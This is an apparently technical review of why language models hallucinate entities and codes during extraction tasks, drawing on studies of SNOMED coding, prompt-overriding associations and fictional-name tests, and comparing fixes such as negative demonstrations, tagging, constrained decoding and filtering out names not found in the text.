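Some extraction tasks require the model to recall part of the output from its training because the text doesn't contain it. For example, a doctor's note may contain the term "hypertension" but not its SNOMED CT code. When three recent models had no candidate codes to choose from in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, about 11% to 19% of the codes they assigned did not exist.

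The rate is much higher, at 19% to 55%, when each distinct code is counted only once. Suppose a model outputs 17 real codes five times each and 15 different invented codes once each. Invented codes make up 15% of the 100 outputs but 47% of the 32 distinct codes.

The study found a similar pattern, in which the models repeated a few invented codes often but produced many others only once or a few times. In the setting with the highest rate, 18.8% of all codes and 55.0% of distinct codes did not exist, so the average real code appeared about five times as often as the average invented one. The 18.8% rate is more relevant to someone checking every entry, and the 55.0% rate to someone compiling a list of the codes used.

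These errors almost disappeared when the models had five candidates for each term. A search program retrieved the SNOMED concepts with the most similar names. The table compares this method, called retrieval, with a prompt in which the model extracted the terms and recalled the codes itself:

| Model | Retrieval | Nonexistent, all codes | Nonexistent, distinct codes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
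| GPT-5.2 | No | 13.6% | 28.3% | 72.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 15.6% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 10.9% | 24.9% | 68.5% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.003% | 0.02% | 20.4% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 17.8% | 34.5% | 72.2% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 0.003% | 0.02% | 19.6% | 25.2% |

Precision and recall fell sharply with retrieval. A model that must choose from five candidates can still choose a real but wrong code, and it can't choose the right one if it isn't among the five. But the overall effect of retrieval is unclear, because another score, based on how much correctly coded text overlaps with the gold annotation, rose for all three models.

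"Recall" can also be a misleading description of the invented codes. A SNOMED code ends in a check digit, calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors. Nearly all the invented codes had the wrong check digit, so the models can't have memorised them from a correct copy of the catalogue and had learned only what a code looks like. Other errors look more like recall. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave the right code from LOINC, a different medical catalogue, and about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes in most settings were real but retired.

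*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, for facts no rule can predict, a model with well-calibrated probabilities must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. This gives a reason to expect models to invent codes mainly for rare concepts. The SNOMED researchers found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept is and how often the models invented a code for it. However, they measured frequency in hospital notes rather than in the models' training data, so their finding does not refute the theory.

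The proof also does not cover ordinary extraction, where the answer should come from a supplied text. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why hallucinations must occur in such tasks, since a checker can remove any output that the source does not support.

### Associations that override the prompt

A learned association can override what the prompt states, even when no statistical law requires it to. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be there.

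Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions of this kind, each with two possible answers. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The prompts contained the information needed to choose correctly, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the errors.

In a second test, the models had to choose between two similar scientists. Each of the 2,925 questions gave a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one out. The researchers also asked separately about the facts needed to decide. The table shows four of the eight model settings:

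| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, profiles supplied | Errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |

The model made many errors even though it answered both factual questions correctly when asked each one separately. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the errors almost disappeared. Extraction is closer to this second condition because the input text supplies the evidence.

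Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a ratio. If *y<sub>s</sub>* is the wrong answer, *y\** the right one and *π* the frequency in training of the association behind each, then:

$$\frac{P(y_s \mid \text{prompt})}{P(y^* \mid \text{prompt})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{P(y_s \mid \text{prompt}, \text{association } s)}{P(y^* \mid \text{prompt}, \text{association } *)}$$

A common enough association can therefore make the wrong answer more probable. But the derivation assumes the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two associations, which is close to assuming that the evidence has no effect on the model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger evidence in the prompt can reverse the result.

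Hu and colleagues could not measure the frequencies because the models' training data is private. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which does not fit the simpler explanation that models favour famous people. They suggest that specific links matter instead, such as the one between Einstein and relativity. In extraction, a well-known company might then be no more likely than an obscure one to lead a model to add an outside name, unless training links the company strongly to that name.

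Both tests made the models choose between two answers, so the models did not have to invent a name and could not leave a field empty. The tests show that associations from training can override a prompt, but not how often this leads a model to add entities to a list.

### A test with fictional names

Researchers can test for recall by replacing the real names in the input with fictional ones, such as changing "Microsoft reported higher profits on Tuesday" to "Veltrane reported higher profits on Tuesday". Training has not linked "Veltrane" to a founder, so if the model stops listing Bill Gates, the company's name was the cue for the error.

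Running both versions with and without a demonstration separates the effect of the familiar name from that of the demonstration. The demonstration itself must stay the same, and every prompt needs the same instruction and description of the output format. Suppose that none of the inputs names a person, and that these invented figures are the shares of inputs for which the model returns one:

| Company in the input | No demonstration | One demonstration |
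|---|---|---|
| Real | 6% | 9% |
| Fictional | 1% | 4% |

The real name adds five percentage points with or without the demonstration, which suggests recall. Recall cannot explain the three points that the demonstration adds with either name. These could come from copying or overgeneralisation, and to tell which, researchers would still need to replace the names in the demonstration and compare full demonstrations with partly empty ones.

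Recall and overgeneralisation could also reinforce each other. If each acted separately, the figure for a real name with a demonstration would be about 9%. A figure of 14% would suggest that the demonstration makes the model more likely to fill the field, and that the model then recalls the name from its training.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowledgeless Language Models* that a description can identify someone without a name, as "the 44th President" does. A text that uses the fictional name Veltrane but adds the description "the maker of Windows" could therefore still lead a model to Bill Gates.

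### Results with fictional and anonymised texts

The closest existing experiment uses questions rather than lists. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions. They then made ten fictional versions of each text, replacing all the names, dates and numbers but keeping the structure and logic. They confirmed by web search that the new names did not already exist.

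All nine models scored 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points lower with the fictional versions on questions whose answer is in the text, and the drop was statistically significant for six. But at most about 1% of the wrong answers matched the answer from the real Wikipedia text. Familiar names seem to help models use a text, even when the models do not repeat a memorised answer.

The 1% figure does not show that recall is equally rare in ordinary extraction. Replacing every name removes the cue for recall, so a model given a text about Veltrane is unlikely to mention Bill Gates. Questions with no answer in the text are more relevant, because a model that recalls facts should answer them more often when the names are real. Tighidet and colleagues found slight evidence of this, but their results were mixed. On simple questions of this kind, replacing real names with fictional ones changed accuracy by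 between −2.4 and +2.9 points, depending on the model.

Accuracy fell as the share of entities replaced with fictional ones rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. A text that says something false about a real company conflicts with what the model has learned, whereas a wholly fictional text does not. Mixed texts are therefore useful for testing such conflicts but are a poor substitute for wholly fictional ones.

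Earlier work on relation extraction (identifying how entities are connected) also found that entity names affect models' results. *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that models trained on factual documents performed poorly when the entities were changed. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) reports that changing how the prompt presented entity names lowered GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio by up to 17.6 points. This ratio measures how much a model relies on remembered answers over the text.

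Placeholders are easier to produce than fictional names, but they remove more information. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced names with labels such as "&lt;LOC&gt;-1" in eleven benchmarks. Scores usually fell, by 22 to 47 points on questions about retrieved documents. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where all five models did at least as well as before. Giving each entity its own label worked much better than replacing every name with the same marker.

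Such labels would spoil an extraction test because "LOC" reveals that the entity is a place. Deußer and colleagues also anonymised the examples in their prompts, which was reasonable for studying privacy. In a test for recall, doing so would change both the demonstration and the input, making it impossible to tell which change mattered.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same text, but replaced most names with placeholders for one model in each pair. That model had almost no ability to answer factual questions from memory. When given retrieved Wikipedia passages, however, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders scored 63.4 on trivia questions and declined to answer 17% of the time, while its counterpart scored 52.8 and declined 10% of the time.

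This is stronger evidence that remembered names interfere with a model's use of a text, because the two models had the same design and amount of training. But the placeholder model also received anonymised questions and passages, so part of the gain may come from the simpler input. Cohen and colleagues tested question answering, so it is still unknown whether such a model would add fewer names to an extracted list.

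## Prompt and output changes that reduce hallucinated entities

Developers can try to prevent hallucinated entities by changing the demonstration or the output format, and can use a program to remove some afterwards. Few studies of these changes count invented names directly.

### Demonstrations with nothing to extract

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *GPT-NER* that language models strongly tend to label entities in text that contains none. They asked GPT-3 to look for one entity type at a time and copy out each sentence with marks around the entities. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, they gave GPT-3 a single demonstration, "Columbus is a city", with "Columbus" marked as a location. GPT-3 then marked "Hendrix" as a location in a sentence about the sale of a rare Hendrix song.

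"Hendrix" is in the sentence, so this error, though described as hallucination, is a wrong label and not a fabricated entity. Overgeneralisation could explain it, since the demonstration fits the rule "every sentence contains a location". But a single example with no comparison can't show that the demonstration caused the error.

One remedy is to include a demonstration with no entities, as evidence against the rule that every text contains one. Palen-Michel, Pickering and colleagues (2024) did this in *OpenNER 1.0* when they tested two 32-billion-parameter models on a collection of datasets in 52 languages. Each prompt had five demonstrations, four with at least one entity and one with none.

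Palen-Michel and colleagues ran a small trial on English news, in which adding five demonstrations raised the F1 of one model, Aya-Expanse, from 67.4 to 74.9. They did not test the empty demonstration separately, so its share of the gain is unknown. They also did not report how many names the models invented.

A demonstration with no entities is a small part of a five-shot prompt, but in a one-shot prompt it would be the only example. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this could cause problems. With only two or four demonstrations, choosing the training sentences most similar to the input worked worse than choosing at random. They think this is because the sentences most similar to an entity-free input usually have no entities either. The model then has no example of how to mark an entity, and it may answer in an arbitrary format.

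A partly empty demonstration should avoid this problem. For example, a demonstration that names two people and a place but no organisation shows the model how to write both a name and an empty field. With several demonstrations, developers can also vary the types that appear and the number of names.

Wang and colleagues' smallest training set had some of this variety. Its eight sentences included one positive and one negative example for each of four entity types. GPT-3 reached an F1 of about 60 with these sentences, while a conventional model trained on them scored close to 0. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version without the negative examples, so the result doesn't show how much they helped.

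### Negative cases with reasons

A demonstration can also name words that the model should reject and explain why. Li and Zhang (2023), in *How far is Language Model from 100% Few-shot Named Entity Recognition*, tested this with GPT-4 on medical abstracts. They used the format from *PromptNER*, in which the model lists each candidate on its own line with a verdict of true or false and a reason. In their example, "Apomorphine" is true because it is a chemical, and "impact" is false because it is a verb.

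Prompts with both positive and negative cases scored higher than prompts with positive cases alone. However, Li and Zhang also developed a method that chooses examples related to the input, and negative cases raised its score on one dataset but lowered it on the other.

These scores don't show whether negative cases reduce the number of invented names. The study also uses "one-shot" to mean one example entity per type, rather than a prompt with one demonstration.

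Writing a verdict and a reason for every candidate makes the output longer and gives the model more chances to break the format. Li and Zhang found many answers that did not follow the template.

Negative cases may do little about names such as "Geneva", because they teach the model to reject words that are in the text. A developer could add a case such as "Paris, false, not in the text". That might help, but it would also give the model another name to copy from the prompt.

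### Asking the model to verify each entity

To reduce over-labelling, Wang and colleagues added a self-verification step. For each entity that GPT-3 had marked, they gave the model the sentence again and asked whether the word was an entity of the given type, such as a location. If the model answered "no", they dropped the entity. The verification prompt could include its own demonstrations, with both "yes" and "no" answers.

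The table shows scores before and after verification with demonstrations. In these tests, Wang and colleagues chose the extraction demonstrations for their similarity to individual words in the input.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 88.5 → 89.8 | 91.4 → 92.1 | 90.0 → 90.9 |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 79.2 → 79.9 | 84.3 → 84.5 | 81.7 → 82.2 |
| ACE2004 | 72.2 → 73.3 | 75.0 → 75.1 | 73.6 → 74.2 |
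| ACE2005 | 71.7 → 72.8 | 74.2 → 75.5 | 73.0 → 73.6 |
| GENIA | 61.4 → 61.9 | 66.7 → 67.0 | 64.1 → 64.4 |

The gains from verification are small, although Wang and colleagues describe it as effective. Judging by the scores, wrong entities on CoNLL-2003 fell from about 11.8 to about 10.5 per 100 gold entities. Precision improved most on ACE2004, from 65.3 to 70.2, when they chose demonstrations by the similarity of whole sentences.

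The rise in recall is surprising, because a step that only removes entities should not find any new ones. This may be because GPT-3 searched for each type separately and could give the same name two types, so removing the wrong type might have allowed the right one to count.

When Li and Zhang used the same kind of verification with GPT-4, it helped even less. F1 rose by at most 0.35 points across four tests and did not change in one of them.

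Self-verification is also a poor test for fabricated names. If the model returns "Geneva" for a sentence that doesn't contain it, the next prompt asks whether the word "Geneva" in the sentence is a location. The question presupposes that the word is there, and the model may answer "yes" because Geneva is a place. Each entity also needs its own call to the model, so verification takes a lot of computation for texts with many names.

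### Copying the text with tags

In GPT-NER's format, the correct output for the running example would be "[person Chen] resigned from the board on Tuesday". A program could detect an added name such as "Acme" by removing the tags and comparing the result with the input. The sentence contains "Chen" only once, so the model can't list the name twice without changing the text.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 100 news sentences and found that tagging worked far better than two other output formats. F1 was 92.7 with tags, 38.7 when the model listed names with their positions, and 29.8 when it wrote a label for every word. This does not show that tagging is better than a plain list, because the other two formats require the model to count or to keep two sequences aligned, which models do badly.

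Palen-Michel and colleagues found that, without demonstrations, Aya-Expanse had an F1 of 67.4 with tags and 61.5 with lists grouped by type. The difference was only about one point for the fine-tuned models that Zhan and colleagues tested, so fine-tuning may make the format less important.

In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) warn that models tend to "fix" text when copying it, by correcting typos, changing capitalisation or even correcting factual errors. Across four tasks, they found tagging the most robust approach. Having the model return only the relevant passages was competitive and used fewer tokens, because the output did not include the whole text.

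*Semantic Span Annotation* (Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested tagging on eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-Mini. The models were told to copy each document word for word and add tags, and a program matched the tagged passages to the original. The most common failure was leaving out entities. Goyal and colleagues did not count hallucinated entities or compare tagging with listing entities, so the study does not show that tagging reduces hallucination.

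Their results suggest that demonstrations may help less when most inputs contain no entities. They tested prompts that defined every label, with and without three demonstrations. Adding the demonstrations raised F1 for all eight models on medical abstracts, which average 17.8 entities each. On sentences from financial filings, which average 0.3 each, it lowered F1 for seven of the eight. Claude Opus 4.6's F1, for example, fell from 57.5 to 53.0.

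If all three financial demonstrations contained entities, overgeneralisation could explain the drop. But each test used only 100 sentences, with about 30 entities in total, so some of the drops may be due to chance. The two datasets also differ in many other ways, including text length and the number of labels.

### Restricting the output to words from the text

A developer who controls how the model selects tokens can prevent fabricated names altogether. LogitMatch, a method by Semin and colleagues, lets the model write its list normally until it begins the text of an entity. The entity's first token must then come from the input, and each later token must either continue the same passage or end the entity.

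With this restriction, the model can't write "Acme" for the sentence about Chen. It can still write "Chen" twice, because both entries match the input. If it starts an organisation entry, it has to fill the entry with something from the sentence, such as "board".

Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, apply a similar restriction to tagged text. Their program tracks how much of the input the model has copied. At each step, it sets the probability of every token to zero unless the token continues the text exactly or forms part of a valid tag. If *y* is the output, *x* is the input and "strip" means removing the tags, the finished output must satisfy:

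$$\text{strip}(y) = x$$

Requiring the model to copy each word exactly once rules out both fabricated names and over-generated mentions. The restriction applies only to the answer, so models can still reason freely before answering.

Štulc and Drchal tested six open-weight models on six datasets. The output failed to match the input in about 56 of 255,312 runs (0.022%). In every failure, a reasoning model had used up its token limit or had never finished reasoning. Context-based prompting, an alternative without the restriction, lost 8.5% of the passages it proposed. The restriction did not measurably increase computation compared with ordinary tagging, though copying a long document still takes many more tokens than listing a few names.

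With this method, the model can still choose the wrong words. If it has learned the rule "fill every type", it can no longer invent "Acme" and "Geneva", but it can tag "board" as an organisation and "Tuesday" as a place. The restriction would replace fabricated entities with background mentions without correcting the rule. Many commercial services also don't give developers the necessary control over individual tokens.

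### Extracting first and assigning types afterwards

Shlyk and colleagues address background mentions by splitting the task into two steps. The model first lists candidates for the requested types. It then receives the list and the original passage, and tags each candidate in the passage with whatever type fits the context. A program discards candidates tagged with a type the user did not request. This removed the proteins LPA1 and LPA3 from a list of chemicals.

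The first prompt also includes annotation guidelines, such as a definition of "chemical" and rules for handling abbreviations. To separate the effects, Shlyk and colleagues tested the guidelines and the second step individually. The table shows F1 for finding chemicals in full-length articles:

| Model | Neither | Second step only | Guidelines only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.4 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 |
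| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 82.4 |

Across three datasets, the second step alone raised F1 by an average of 3.5 points, the guidelines alone by 1.8, and the two together by 5.3. The second step mainly improved precision by removing false positives, while the guidelines helped the models find more entities. Guidelines with one example worked better than five examples without guidelines, which may be the most useful result for one-shot prompting.

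The second step could also remove fabricated names, though Shlyk and colleagues did not measure hallucination, and most of the candidates they removed were real mentions of other types. If the first step returned "Chen", "Tuesday" and "Acme", the model could tag "Chen" as a person and "Tuesday" as a date, but would find no "Acme" in the sentence to tag. This works only if the model copies the sentence accurately.

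The second step adds one call per passage, whereas GPT-NER's self-verification adds one per entity. On abstracts about diseases and chemicals, the two-step method had much higher recall than GPT-NER (81.9% against 47.5%) but slightly lower precision (76.8% against 79.8%).

Li and Zhang's results similarly suggest that models are better at choosing an entity's type than at finding entities. When they assumed that GPT-4 had already found every entity mention in a sentence, F1 rose from 81–93 to 96–99. The second step uses this strength at choosing types, but it can't recover a name that the first step missed.

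### Discarding names that are not in the text

The simplest check is to discard every name that a program can't find in the input. *LangExtract* records the position of each extraction in the source text and leaves the position blank if it can't find one, so a developer can remove those entries with one line of code. The software also warns developers if an answer in a demonstration isn't copied word for word from the demonstration's text, since such an answer could teach the model to paraphrase. The documentation gives no figures for how much either feature helps.

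The table applies the check to the original output for "Chen resigned from the board on Tuesday", along with two further errors that a model might make:

| Output | Found in the sentence? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, person | Yes | Kept, correctly |
| Chen, person (second listing) | Yes, but only once | Kept unless there is a count limit |
| Acme, organisation | No | Discarded, correctly |
| Geneva, place | No | Discarded, correctly |
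| Tuesday, place | Yes | Kept, wrongly |
| Chen, organisation | Yes | Kept, wrongly |

For the original four names, discarding "Acme" and "Geneva" raises precision from 25% to 50%. Limiting each name to the number of times it appears in the text then removes the second "Chen" and raises precision to 100%.

The value of removing unsupported names depends on which errors a model makes. Only about 1.4% of the errors in Qian's threat reports were unsupported names, so removing them would hardly have changed precision. The small models that Zheng and colleagues tested on financial texts would have benefited more, because 3.6% to 8.2% of the names they returned were not in the input.

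The check also deletes correct names that appear in a different form in the text, such as "United Nations" where the text has "UN", unless the program accepts aliases or a person first reviews the names it could not find. It is unsuitable for medical codes and other identifiers that the text does not contain. Retrieving a list of valid candidates works better for those.

Developers should keep a record of the discarded names, because the check hides the problem without changing the model's behaviour. If many of the names match the demonstration, a different demonstration may help. Removing the neurons involved in copying is a more drastic option, but researchers have tried it only on small models and simple tasks.

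### A rewritten one-shot prompt

The original prompt asked for people, organisations and places, and its demonstration contained one of each. The version below still has one demonstration, but it includes several of the changes described above:

| Line of the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| List the people, organisations and places that the text names. | Limits the answer to names in the text. |
| Copy each name exactly as it is written in the text. | Allows a program to find the name with a simple search. |
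| List each name once, even if it appears several times. | Discourages over-generated mentions. A program can count the occurrences later. |
| Leave out dates, job titles and groups without a name. | Excludes background mentions such as "Tuesday" and "board". |
| A text may name any number of entities. If there are none of a type, write "none". | Gives the model a correct answer for a missing type. |
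| Example text: Okafor and Ruiz flew to Quellmar on Monday before the committee voted. | Has two people, a place and no organisation. The invented place name makes copying easier to detect. |
| Example answer: person Okafor, person Ruiz, organisation none, place Quellmar. | Contradicts the rule "fill every type" and shows how to write both a name and an empty field. |
| The answer leaves out "Monday" because it is a date, and "committee" because it is not a name. | Gives two negative cases with reasons. |
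| New text: Chen resigned from the board on Tuesday. | Supplies the input. |
| Answer: | Marks where the model should begin. |

The correct answer is "person Chen, organisation none, place none". A program can then remove the "none" entries, discard any name that is not in the new text, and merge duplicates. It should search only the new text, not the whole prompt.

The new demonstration, like the original, fits the rule "give three names". Any single demonstration has a fixed number of names, so only the instruction can specify that the number varies.

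No study has tested this combination of changes, so developers should compare it with their original prompt on texts that name no entities and on texts that name organisations. If the model starts to miss organisations, a second demonstration that names a company but no people could help, although the prompt would no longer be one-shot.
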